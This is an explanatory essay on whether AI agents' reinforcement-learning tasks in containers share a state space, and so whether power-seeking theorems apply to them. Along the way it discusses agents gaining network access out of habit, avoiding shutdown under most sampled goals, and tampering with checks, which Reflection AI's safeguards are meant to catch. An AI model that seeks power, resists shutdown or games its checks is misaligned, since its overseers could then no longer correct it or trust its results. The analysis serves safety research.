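# Do shells, containers and browsers give AI agents' training tasks a common state space?

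## How agents are trained on computers, and why a shared state space matters

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. They type commands, edit files, click buttons and read what comes back. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it does more of what scored well. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, call the software settings for such training central to how the leading companies build their models. To train its model Beam, Reflection AI cut a pool of several million candidate tasks to nearly one million and ran over 100 million attempts in about four weeks, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

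According to an older argument in AI safety, most goals give an agent reason to gain resources and keep its options open. Whether that argument applies to agents trained this way depends on what their tasks have in common.

In one task, an agent receives a Python repository (the folder that holds a software project's code and its history) and a user's bug report, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. In another, from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a user is reading lecture notes while a music video plays in the VLC media player, and wants to pause the video with a keyboard shortcut without leaving the notes. The agent must find and change the right setting.

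An internet connection might help with either task. The agent could download a library that the project needs, or look up the setting's name in VLC. An agent trained on both tasks might learn one lesson, that gaining network access is useful, or two different lessons that sound alike in English. It could learn a single lesson only if being connected were the same feature of the situation in both tasks, some action available in both brought it about, and it raised the score in both. Running both tasks on a computer doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

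### The software and the tasks

An operating system, such as Windows or Ubuntu, manages a computer's files, devices and processes (running programs). A shell is a text interface to the operating system. The user types a command, such as `ls` to list the files in a folder, and reads the output. According to Reflection AI, the dominant way to give a text-only model control of a computer is a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands.

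A container is an isolated environment with its own files, processes and network settings. Each one starts from an image, a stored template of files and installed programs, so one image can produce thousands of identical containers. OSWorld instead uses virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer, and resets them from a snapshot, a saved copy of the machine's complete state. Browser automation means operating a web browser through code. Playwright, the library that Xie and colleagues use to check tasks in Chrome, can control several browsers with one set of commands.

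Three public collections of tasks come up often in this field. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, each with at least one test that fails before the correct change and passes after it. OSWorld has 369 desktop tasks in ordinary applications, each with its own starting set-up and checking script. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench as a set of 89 hand-made command-line tasks, from compiling code to configuring systems.

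All three began as tests of ability, but their format can also be used for training. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 further examples from 37 other projects for training, though they used them for imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. Testing and training are more closely linked for terminal tasks. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes with an official scoring program called Harbor. Harbor's documentation defines a task as a folder with an instruction, an environment and a test script that writes a number into a reward file. Reflection AI required this format for every terminal task it trained on, and one service supplied its containers for both training and evaluation.

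### One training episode

In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) had language models write 3,255 terminal tasks and trained three small models on them. In one type of task, the model has to produce a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents.

The episode begins when the training program starts a container from the task's image, with the files the task needs already in place. The agent receives the instruction in plain language, with a few standing rules, such as one command per turn. It writes some reasoning and then a command, perhaps one to list the folder. The shell runs the command and returns its output, with a note of whether it succeeded. That reply becomes part of the conversation, and the agent chooses its next command, which might compute the checksum and then write it to a file.

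This can go on for 16 turns. The container keeps running throughout, so a file the agent writes in its second turn is still there in the ninth, and a process it starts continues between turns.

When the agent declares the task done or runs out of turns, the checker runs tests on the final state of the container. The agent has not seen these tests, which might check, for example, whether the right file exists and contains the right code. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The model makes 16 attempts at each task in a training batch. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It raises the probability of what the model wrote in attempts that went better than expected, lowers it for those that went worse, and limits the size of each change.

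After that, the container is no longer needed. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library of training tools, specifies a fresh environment for every attempt, and Reflection AI calls its own containers disposable. The checksum file, the running processes and any network connections the agent opened are all gone, but the model's weights keep their changes.

Larger operations add safeguards to this loop. For repository tasks, Reflection AI tests the agent's code changes in a separate environment, so that the agent cannot pass by tampering with the container it worked in. A second model then checks passing submissions for signs of cheating. The attempts are also longer, with a median of about 12 minutes and roughly one in fifty running for more than an hour.

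### States, actions and rewards

Theorists describe such episodes with a few terms, and an imaginary container is enough to define them. Suppose only three facts about this container can change: whether the network is connected, whether a finished report is in the folder, and whether a certain library is installed.

A state is one complete combination of these facts, for instance "connected, no report, library installed". There are eight combinations, and together they make up the state space. An action is something the agent can do; here it can connect to the network, write the report or install the library. The transition function gives the next state for every pairing of a state with an action. Installing the library works from a connected state, while from a disconnected one the command returns an error and nothing changes. With eight states and three actions, the whole function fits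 in a table of 24 lines. (Where chance plays a part, each line holds the odds of the possible next states.)

The reward function scores states. One task might give 1 point if the report exists, while another task gives 1 point if the library is present. The two tasks have the same table of transitions and differ only in their scoring. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action for each state, such as "if disconnected, connect; otherwise install the library". In a trained agent, the weights produce the policy.

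Real environments are far bigger. The projects in SWE-bench average about 3,000 files, not counting tests, and every possible edit to any of them produces a different state. The agent also sees only part of the state at a time. Xie and colleagues therefore include observations in their formal definition of a computer task. The state is the whole desktop machine, and the agent receives a screenshot or a text description of the windows and buttons on the screen.

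### The averaging argument and where it came from

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, hold the states, the actions and the transition function fixed and let the reward function vary. They ask which actions the best policies have in common across all those rewards. In many environments, they prove, most reward functions make it optimal to move toward states that keep more options open. (They measure this with a quantity called POWER, roughly the average of the best value attainable from a state.)

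The made-up container illustrates the result. An agent with a working connection can finish with neither the report nor the library, with either one, or with both. An agent that can't connect can finish with nothing or with the report. If every possible finish gets a random score between 0 and 1, and each agent picks the best finish open to it, the connected agent averages 0.8 (the best of four scores) and the disconnected agent about 0.67 (the best of two). Some scorings will still favor the disconnected agent, and a task could even reward staying offline. The result applies to optimal policies under most scorings, and Turner and colleagues leave extending it to trained policies to later work.

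The idea predates the mathematics. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took explicit steps against it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off because it could then play no more chess. Space, time, energy and matter would also help it with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro's papers as pioneering and gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some things are useful means to "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

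Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's machine for calculating the digits of pi would both operate in one physical universe, where matter and energy are the same whatever the goal, so a shared state space could be taken for granted. Turner and colleagues make the same assumption in their mathematics when they fix the transition function. That assumption is not guaranteed to hold when agents are trained on computers. Each task has its own container as well as its own reward function, so the environment may change along with the goal.

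### What tasks can share

"These tasks share an environment" can mean at least three things.

Tasks may share an interface, which is how the agent sends commands and receives results. Developers like common interfaces because they save work. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes one for containerized environments, with the same few calls to reset an environment, take a step in it and read its state, whether the task is coding, web browsing or a game. But the same call can move a piece on a game board in one environment and load a web page in another, so we can infer almost nothing about what actions do from a common interface.

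Tasks may share a transition function, so that the same command in the same situation has the same effect. Tasks can have the same interface without sharing a transition function. For example, Reflection AI puts a filter between each container and the internet. The filter can allow a connection, refuse it, or redirect a request for a library to an internal copy of the public archive. An agent can therefore run the same `pip install` command, the usual way to add a Python library, in two containers and get the library in one and an error in the other. One could also count the filter's settings as part of the state, in which case both containers follow the same transition function from different starting states. Whether they share a transition function therefore depends on what one counts as part of the state.

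Tasks could instead share the state itself, by running on one machine whose changes persist from task to task, as on a person's laptop. If the agent gained network access while repairing the bug, it would still have that access when it turned to VLC. Training usually prevents this by giving each attempt a new container or a restored snapshot. One small exception is that Reflection AI's containers in the same cluster send their permitted web traffic through a common service that keeps copies of what it fetches, so one agent's download can speed up another's.

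An agent could learn different things depending on what its training tasks share. If state persists between tasks, access gained in one helps in later ones, so the agent has a reason to keep it. If the containers are separate and share only the transition function, a connection opened in one episode is no use in the next. In both cases, though, the agent could learn that connecting helps, and its weights could carry that lesson into later episodes. If the tasks share only an interface, the agent may carry over no more than a habit of typing certain commands, whether or not they are useful.

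The argument of Turner and colleagues requires tasks to have the same states and the same transition function. It does not obviously require one physical machine, because the same mathematical description applies to two identical copies. It is doubtful that the bug repair and the VLC setting meet this requirement. An agent usually repairs the bug through shell commands in a container and changes the VLC setting with a mouse and keyboard on a desktop, although the OSWorld desktop includes a terminal in which some of the same commands would work. The files and programs differ almost completely. The two tasks may still share a few coarse features, such as whether the network can be reached, but it takes a further argument to show that these are enough.

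## What the power-seeking theorems require

The averaging argument has exact assumptions, so one can check a set of training tasks against each of them. Turner and colleagues vary only the reward function. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent sees the full state at every step.

### Calculating POWER

A reward function in this setting assigns each state a number, which the agent receives for each step it spends there. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 0, the agent cares about little beyond the next step, and it becomes more patient as γ approaches 1. The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the largest expected discounted total the agent can achieve starting from that state.

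POWER is then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent gets whatever it does. The factor in front turns the discounted total into roughly an average reward per step. Otherwise the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. At a dead end with reward r, the agent collects r forever, for a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the initial r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so a dead end has a POWER of 1/2.

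Now suppose the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and stay there. From the next step on, it can collect the larger of two random numbers forever. The same cancellation leaves that larger number, which averages 2/3.

The options have to last. In another part of the map Turner and colleagues use, the agent can visit a neighboring state but can't stay there, so it can collect a high reward there only every other step. For a very patient agent, POWER in that position is about 0.58, between the values for the dead end and the state with two lasting options.

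With k lasting outcomes in reach, the chance that all k random rewards fall below x is x^k, so the largest of them averages k/(k + 1). This formula gives the figures for the imaginary container in the previous section, 0.8 for four possible finishes and about 0.67 for two. It holds for γ near 1, when the steps spent reaching an outcome hardly count. At γ = 0 only the next state's reward matters, so every next state has the same chance of being the best, however many options lie beyond it.

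Under this formula, POWER levels off quickly as outcomes are added. Going from one outcome to two adds 0.17, while going from 100 to 200 adds only 0.005. But after the second increase, half of all random scorings have their best outcome among the new hundred. The average gain from extra options can therefore be tiny even when they include the best outcome for a large share of goals.

POWER also hardly differs between states that the agent can switch between at will. Turner and colleagues prove that if each of two states can reach the other with certainty in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So if one command connects a container to the network and another disconnects it, being connected adds almost nothing to the agent's POWER. The earlier figures of 0.8 and 0.67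 were for a connected agent and one that could never connect.

### From an average to "most" reward functions

These numbers all depend on the rewards being uniformly random. If the distribution always rewards only the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER on the map. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem with a symmetry argument.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with a cherry or an apple. Any three different scores, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the top score in two of them, and a piece of fruit gets it in four. Mathematicians call the full set of rearrangements an orbit. The count is the same for any three different scores, so we don't have to assume how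 likely each score is, only count every rearrangement equally.

In the theorems, "most" means that in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favor the action with more options as favor the alternative. The proof pairs reward functions. Suppose the region to the right contains a copy of the region to the left, meaning the states can be relabeled so that whatever the agent could do on the left, it could also do on the right. Then swapping the rewards pairs every reward function that makes left strictly better with one that makes right strictly better.

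Turner and colleagues admit that exact copies of this kind are hard to find, so they prove another theorem, for agents that maximize their average reward in the long run. This theorem compares only the places where an agent can end up, so it applies to many more environments, but it gives no information about which actions the agent takes on the way.

The swapping is hard to apply to training tasks. One task might reward a finished report and another an installed library, and exchanging those two scores makes sense. But the orbit also contains reward functions that favor an empty folder or a repository with half its files missing, and hardly anyone would write tasks like those. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. "Most reward functions" in the theorem therefore doesn't mean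 "most tasks" in a training set, and applying a result about one to the other requires examining the tasks.

Even within the theory, a state with high POWER isn't always worth going to. In a counterexample from the same paper, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which three lasting outcomes can be reached. Going northeast leads directly to two of the three, with a POWER of 2/3. North is the best move only if the third outcome has the highest reward, which is true for one reward function in three. For the others, going north takes longer to reach the best outcome.

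### A network that a tenth of the tasks need

The same thing can happen with ordinary task scores. Suppose an agent scores 1 on every task it has the means to solve, 10% of the tasks are impossible without the network, and gaining access lowers the score by 0.02, perhaps because the developers penalize extra time.

| Policy | Tasks that need the network (10%) | Other tasks (90%) | Average score |
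|---|---|---|---|
| Never connect | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Always connect | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Connect only when needed | 0.98 | 1 | 0.998 |

Access is valuable on average. An agent that started every task already connected would score 1, against 0.90 for an agent that could never connect. But taking the steps to connect is the right move on only one task in ten, and on the other nine it lowers the score by 0.02. In the imaginary container, connecting was the right move under half of all random scorings, because two of the four finishes included the library. Real tasks need not be spread so evenly across the possible finishes.

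In the theorems, each reward function also has its own best policy. But a developer trains one agent on all the tasks, and that agent reads the instructions before it acts. It can follow the task-conditioned policy in the bottom row, connecting to the network only for the tasks that need it, which here does better than any fixed habit. A high average value for network access therefore doesn't imply that training will produce an agent that connects out of habit.

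It might still do so, and the table helps to show when. If the instructions give no clue and the agent has to decide at the start, only the top two rows are open to it. "Always connect" then wins whenever the share of tasks that need the network is larger than the cost, and 10% is well above 2%. With partial clues, the agent does best to connect whenever it sees more than a 2% chance of needing to, which could cover a great many tasks. (An agent that can try a task offline first, and connect only if it gets stuck, mostly avoids this problem.)

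The penalty for an unnecessary action may also be zero. In the terminal tasks of Gandhi and colleagues, the reward is 1 or 0, and an unnecessary command doesn't lower it unless the agent runs out of turns. If the agent has turns to spare, "always connect" and "connect only when needed" both score 1, so the reward gives it no reason to avoid unnecessary connections.

Finally, training may stop short of the best policy. In this example, moving from never connecting to always connecting gains 0.08, and learning to tell the tasks apart gains only another 0.018. It seems plausible that some training runs would achieve the large gain but not the small one, though these numbers aren't enough to estimate how often.

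### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli show that much of the argument holds without assuming optimality. They consider any procedure that chooses among outcomes and has an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some fixed rearrangement turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A.

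An agent that picks the Pac-Man outcome with the highest utility is retargetable from death to fruit. So is an agent that picks an outcome at random, or one whose setting is a number from 1 to 6 and that chooses death only when the number is 1. An agent that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable. More generally, any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable, even one that settles for an outcome that is good enough.

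Turner and Tadepalli then treat a whole training process as the procedure and its reward function as the setting. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player collects keys and swords. DQN, a training algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to produce an agent that leaves the first room. Rewards outside that room can't affect what the agent learns, so the process isn't retargetable away from the room. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and discover that it can finish holding either the key from the first room or a sword from elsewhere. The trained agent then stays in the first room if the key has the higher reward, but leaves to fetch the sword if the two rewards are swapped.

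The same should hold for resources in a container. If no training attempt finds a way to connect, the agent can't learn to do it from rewards that depend on connecting. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training algorithms to be more retargetable, but they call this speculation.

It also matters whether rewards depend on actions or on results. Suppose a game offers five opening moves, and every move except "down" kills the player. Most reward functions over the opening move itself lead an optimal agent to choose one of the four fatal moves, while most reward functions over how the game ends lead it to choose "down" and live. Only the second case resembles power-seeking. Many graders for computer tasks check the container's final state, so the tasks fit the theory quite well on this point.

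Retargetability still requires a shared set of outcomes. A rearrangement reassigns scores among the outcomes on one fixed list, so it cannot exchange scores between two tasks with different lists. Turner and Tadepalli also did not see how to apply their result where there are infinitely many states and the agent observes only part of each. An agent reading a terminal observes only part of its machine's state, and nobody can list all the states that machine could be in.

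*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) is about what a trained agent does in situations it has never met. Many different goals can explain the same behavior in training. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behavior equally well. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call all the goals that fit the training behavior the training-compatible goal set, and they assume the agent learns one of these goals at random.

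The agent then enters a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose that carrying on lets it reach n states that it can revisit repeatedly. It receives the shutdown state's reward only once but can collect the rewards of these n states many times. A goal that favors shutdown must therefore give the shutdown state a higher reward than any of the n others. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of any one of the n states produces a goal that favors carrying on. Since the agent visited none of these states in training, the swapped goals fit its training behavior just as well. For each goal that favors shutdown, there are thus at least n that favor carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if n is nine.

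The proof needs a finite environment, rewards that are never negative, a patient agent, and a new situation from which the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training. Because of the last condition, the more a company's real servers have in common with an agent's training containers, the less the proof covers what the agent will do on those servers. The proof also assumes repeated rewards, which are a poor match for a typical computer task that gives one score at the end. Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them.

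The theorems also assume that the agent learns a goal, and Turner came to doubt the usual reasons for thinking so. Turner and Tadepalli explain the problem in a footnote to their 2022 paper, citing an essay Turner wrote that year. The reward determines how the training algorithm changes the network's weights, but that doesn't mean the trained network represents the reward or tries to obtain it, particularly in situations unlike those in training. Turner has since written that the original paper made this mistake strongly and the later one less so, and now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about trained systems. Turner still finds the theorems informative about agents that have their own goals and make plans to reach them.

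If Turner is right, the reward functions in the training set may be the wrong thing to average over. Training on a million tasks adjusts a single set of weights, rather than producing a million agents with one goal each. The resulting agent might have a goal, a collection of habits, or a tendency to follow whatever instructions it is given.

### Objections to sampling goals at random

Philosophers have questioned the argument on other grounds. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires, and asks what we could then predict.

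Gallow first objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from saying that something is worth having to saying that it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but becoming one would take more time than the money is worth, and the attempt would probably fail. Similarly, network access in the example is worth 0.10 on average, but on most tasks it isn't worth giving up 0.02 to get it.

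Gallow proves that in a single decision between two acts, an agent with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This doesn't refute the averaging argument, which concerns the first step of a longer plan. In Gallow's example of a sequence, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and see tomorrow's. Any two prizes are equally likely to be the better one, but only one plan takes the prize on the first day, and all the others begin by waiting. An agent with random desires will therefore very probably wait. Gallow accepts this as a real bias toward choices that allow more choices later.

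But that bias may have little to do with power or safety. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so random desires tend to favor it. By the same reasoning, an agent would tend to seek network access only where doing so leads to more choices. One reader objected that most random goals would favor gaining control early and using it later. Gallow replied that he was "not at all confident" about what random desires would favor in the case they were discussing.

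Gallow and Turner's group also disagree about what an agent can care about. Gallow lets it care about the route as well as the result, so a machine calculating digits of pi might dislike being interrupted to collect resources. In the models of Turner and colleagues, by Gallow's account, the agent is indifferent between two routes to the same result. The reward in many training tasks is closer to what Turner's group assumes. If a checker looks only at the final files, two attempts that leave the same files get the same score. Reflection AI's second model, which checks for cheating, is an exception. Even when the reward ignores the route, the trained agent could still come to care about it, as Gallow allows.

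In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to earlier work by the philosopher David Thorstad, seeking a version of the claim that assumes as little as possible about goals. Tarsney allows goals to be drawn at random from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences in advance, and leaves out agents that don't care what happens. The paper defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about, including gambles among them.

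Tarsney proves that if one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Money, energy and computing power might come close to extending options this way, although Tarsney concedes that treating them this way requires a good deal of idealization.

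Most real choices open some options and close others. For these choices, Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with random goals will probably prefer. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other three at random. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one scores 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome scores 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Each agent can reasonably call the position it prefers more powerful.

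A prediction often requires some knowledge of where an agent's goals come from. That knowledge is hard to get for future superintelligent agents, but the reward functions in a training set are written down in files. A terminal task that requires every test to pass is usually demanding, since nearly every possible final state fails. Tarsney's example suggests that such tasks favor whatever helps an agent reach one particular result over whatever helps it avoid one particular disaster. Tarsney does not claim that real AI agents have random goals, and expects the argument to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-total power. It may have little predictive value in a world with many competing powers.

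*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that power helps with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, out of concern for other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for the third claim has to show that AI agents lack any such competing concerns. The structure of training tasks is relevant to the first two claims but can't establish the third.

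Thorstad also doubts that language models would end up with wildly unsuitable goals, since they have learned from text on nearly every subject and understand a good deal about what people want. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model may act differently with a shell and a score to earn than its answer to a hypothetical question suggests. But it counts against treating every compatible goal as equally likely. An agent's weights already make some behaviors far more probable than others long before it attempts its first terminal task.

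### Conditions for a family of training tasks

The averaging argument applies to a family of training tasks to the extent that the tasks meet these conditions. The last three concern what a trained agent will do, which the theorems about optimal policies don't cover.

1. One list of states and outcomes covers all the tasks, so that any task could in principle score any outcome on the list. Whether separate containers can meet this condition depends on how one describes their states, which is open to dispute.
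2. The same action has the same effect in matching states. One can test this by running the same command in two containers.
3. The agent faces a real fork, where it either gains the resource or goes without it and can't easily change its mind. If one command will still connect it later, connecting now adds almost nothing.
4. The options with the resource include a copy of the options without it. If getting the resource closes off other results, the comparison could go either way.
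5. The tasks reward a broad enough mix of outcomes that many of them call for the resource. The figures to look for are the share of tasks that need it and what it costs to get.
6. The score depends on results, and the attempt is long enough that getting the resource uses up little of it.
7. Training explores well enough to find the resource, and changing the reward changes which outcomes the trained agent brings about.
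8. For a prediction that the agent will acquire the resource out of habit, either it can't cheaply tell which tasks need the resource, or holding back earns it nothing.
9. For a prediction about situations outside training, the agent has learned something that works like a goal, and there is evidence about which goals the training tends to produce.

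## Whether separate containers can count as one state space

One list of states can easily cover every training task. Two copies of the imaginary container, A and B, can share a list if each state is labelled with its container, as in "A, connected, no report, library installed". The combined list has 16 states instead of eight, and the same method works for a million containers.

Counting the containers as one state space adds nothing to the averaging argument, because no action leads from a state in container A to a state in container B. Turner and colleagues define a state's value using only the rewards of states the agent can reach from it. A connected agent in container A can finish in four ways, which gives it a POWER of 0.8. That POWER remains 0.8 even if container B offers a thousand finishes. POWER can be compared across containers, and a state in B may have more of it than a state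 in A, but the training program assigns the agent's container.

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor describe the same problem in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015). They consider features that stay fixed throughout an episode, such as a patient's age in a model of blood sugar. They write that adding such a feature to the state "forms distinct unconnected dynamic chains". They find it more compact to keep a separate table of transitions for each value of the feature.

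Treating each container as a separate environment also has a drawback, because the averaging argument needs many reward functions for one environment and a container usually comes with only one. In SWE-bench, for example, each bug has its own version of a project and its own tests. A million containers are then a million environments with one real task each, and any other reward functions we average over are hypothetical. To treat the million tasks as a million reward functions in one environment, we have to count states in different containers as the same state.

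The same question applies to later work because, according to Thorstad, most other power-seeking theorems build on the model of Turner and colleagues. Thorstad gives a 2015 paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares as the exception.

### When two states count as the same

A state abstraction maps detailed states to a few features, such as whether the network is reachable and whether a library is installed. Any such mapping groups states from different containers. The averaging argument also requires each action to have the same effect on those features in every state of a group.

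The exact conditions come from research on shrinking large Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are environments with states, actions, transitions and rewards. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that starts from a rough grouping of states and splits the groups only until the states in each one behave alike. Solving the smaller problem, which has these groups as its states, also solves the original.

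This kind of equivalence is usually called bisimulation. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012) credits Givan and colleagues with its use for MDPs. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states.

Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, let actions change names as well. An MDP homomorphism consists of a function f, which sends each detailed state to a simplified one, and a function g_s for each state s, which sends the actions available there to simplified actions. Two equations must hold:

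P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = the sum of P(s, a, s″) over all states s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

P and R are the transition probabilities and rewards of the detailed model, and P′ and R′ are those of the simplified one. The first equation means that the simplified model gives the correct probability of moving to each group of states. The second means that the reward does not depend on anything the simplification leaves out. If both hold, an optimal policy for the simplified model yields an optimal policy for the detailed one.

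Ravindran and Barto illustrate the renaming of actions with a grid that is symmetrical about a diagonal, so moving east from one cell is equivalent to moving north from its mirror image. In containers, renaming would let `pip install` in a Python project and `npm install` in a JavaScript project count as one action, "install the library".

The averaging argument requires slightly different conditions, because the reward varies from task to task. The transitions must match across all the containers, and each task's reward must depend only on features that the mapping keeps. The second condition is hard to meet. If the mapping keeps only the network and the library, for example, a checker that tests for a correct checksum will give different scores to states that the mapping treats as identical. We could add a feature such as "this task's result is correct", but the commands that make it true,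 and the number of steps they take, differ from task to task.

Ravindran and Barto use a simple procedure to find the features a mapping must keep. They start from whatever determines the reward, add every feature that influences it, then add every feature that influences those, until none are missing. If a score depends on the library, the mapping must include whatever decides whether the install command works: the network, free disk space, the version of Python, and whether the public archive still offers the package. For a repository with thousands of files, the procedure could easily keep most of the container.

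Ravindran and Barto admit that their conditions are very strict and often allow no useful simplification. In one of their examples, an agent has to collect objects from five rooms and reach a central corridor. The problem as a whole can't be simplified, but the rooms are alike, so one small model of "get the object and leave the room" covers all five. I expect containers to match partially in roughly the same way. They would share a model of installing packages or reaching a server, but have little in common for the rest of the task.

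Even the smallest difference also breaks exact equivalence. Suppose the install command works 99% of the time in one open container and 95% of the time in another. Their states are not bisimilar, although for most purposes they are the same. Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between states. For each action, they add the difference in immediate reward to the discounted distance between the likely next states, and take the largest result over all actions.

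If the agent earns 1 point per step once the library is installed, and the discount rate is 0.9, the highest possible total is 10. The starting states of the two containers are about 0.36 apart by this measure, which is an upper limit on the difference between their optimal values. The actual difference is only about 0.04. Treating the two containers as one would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly.

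Calculating such distances for real containers is infeasible. When Ferns and colleagues tried the exact method on a grid with 100 states, it did not finish, although an approximation based on sampling worked well. The practical alternative is to compare containers a few features at a time.

### Two containers and one install command

Suppose the `pip install` command from earlier works in container A, where the network is open, and fails in container B, where it is closed.

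If the state records only whether the library is installed, the same command leads from "not installed" to "installed" in container A but leaves container B at "not installed". The outcome therefore depends on something the state leaves out. Saying that the command works half the time doesn't solve this, because a second attempt after a failure would then also work half the time, whereas in B every attempt fails.

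Adding the feature "network open" gives both containers one transition function:

| State before the command | State after the command |
|---|---|
| Open, not installed | Open, installed |
| Closed, not installed | Closed, not installed |
| Open, installed | Open, installed |
| Closed, installed | Closed, installed |

Whether the agent has any reason to seek an open network depends on whether its actions can change that feature.

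Suppose a filter outside the container controls the network and the agent can't affect it. No action then leads from the closed states to the open ones, so the table splits into two unconnected halves, like the combined list of A and B. With random scores for the lasting outcomes, an agent that starts without the library has a POWER of 2/3 in the open half and 1/2 in the closed half, so network access is valuable to the agent even though it can't do anything to get it.

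Hallak and colleagues would call the filter setting a context. They define a contextual MDP as a set of MDPs with the same states and actions, whose transitions, rewards and starting-state probabilities depend on the context. This definition fits many containers behind different filters well, but the theorems also require the transitions to match.

Now suppose a command inside the container can open the connection, but the agent must choose at the start between connecting and working offline for good. An agent that connects can finish with or without the library, while one that stays offline can finish only without it. If the score depends only on whether the agent finishes with the library, connecting is strictly better under half of all random scorings and makes no difference under the other half.

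If the score can also depend on the network setting, there are three possible outcomes: network closed without the library, network open without it, and network open with it. Two of the three require connecting, so connecting is best for two thirds of random scorings. The two calculations use the same container and commands and differ only in which outcomes they count as distinct.

### The dispute over how to describe a state

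In the post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner quotes an objection based on this sensitivity from a commenter called "ofer". If a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the state includes the blog's contents, then two different routes can never lead to the same state, because the blog will differ. The graph of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and all its states have equal POWER.

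In the imaginary container, an agent with three commands and ten turns has 3^10, or 59,049, possible command histories. After any first command, 19,683 of them remain. Even an install that fails leaves that many, because the record includes the failure. If every history gets its own random score, connecting first is no better than any other first command.

Turner replied that we can't describe the state however we like. The developers decide what information the agent receives and how it encodes its actions, the task's dynamics determine what happens next, and together these fix the model. In Turner's example, if the "game over" screen in Pac-Man were five googolplex different states, most reward functions would favor dying immediately. But the number of states depends on how the agent encodes the game, and anyone who knows the encoding can see that the screen isn't that many states.

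Another commenter pointed out that the choice of architecture is then the subjective step. Turner accepted that there is no single correct architecture, and proposed to consider each encoding that developers might use, decide which goals they would probably give such an agent, and see what the theory predicts in each case.

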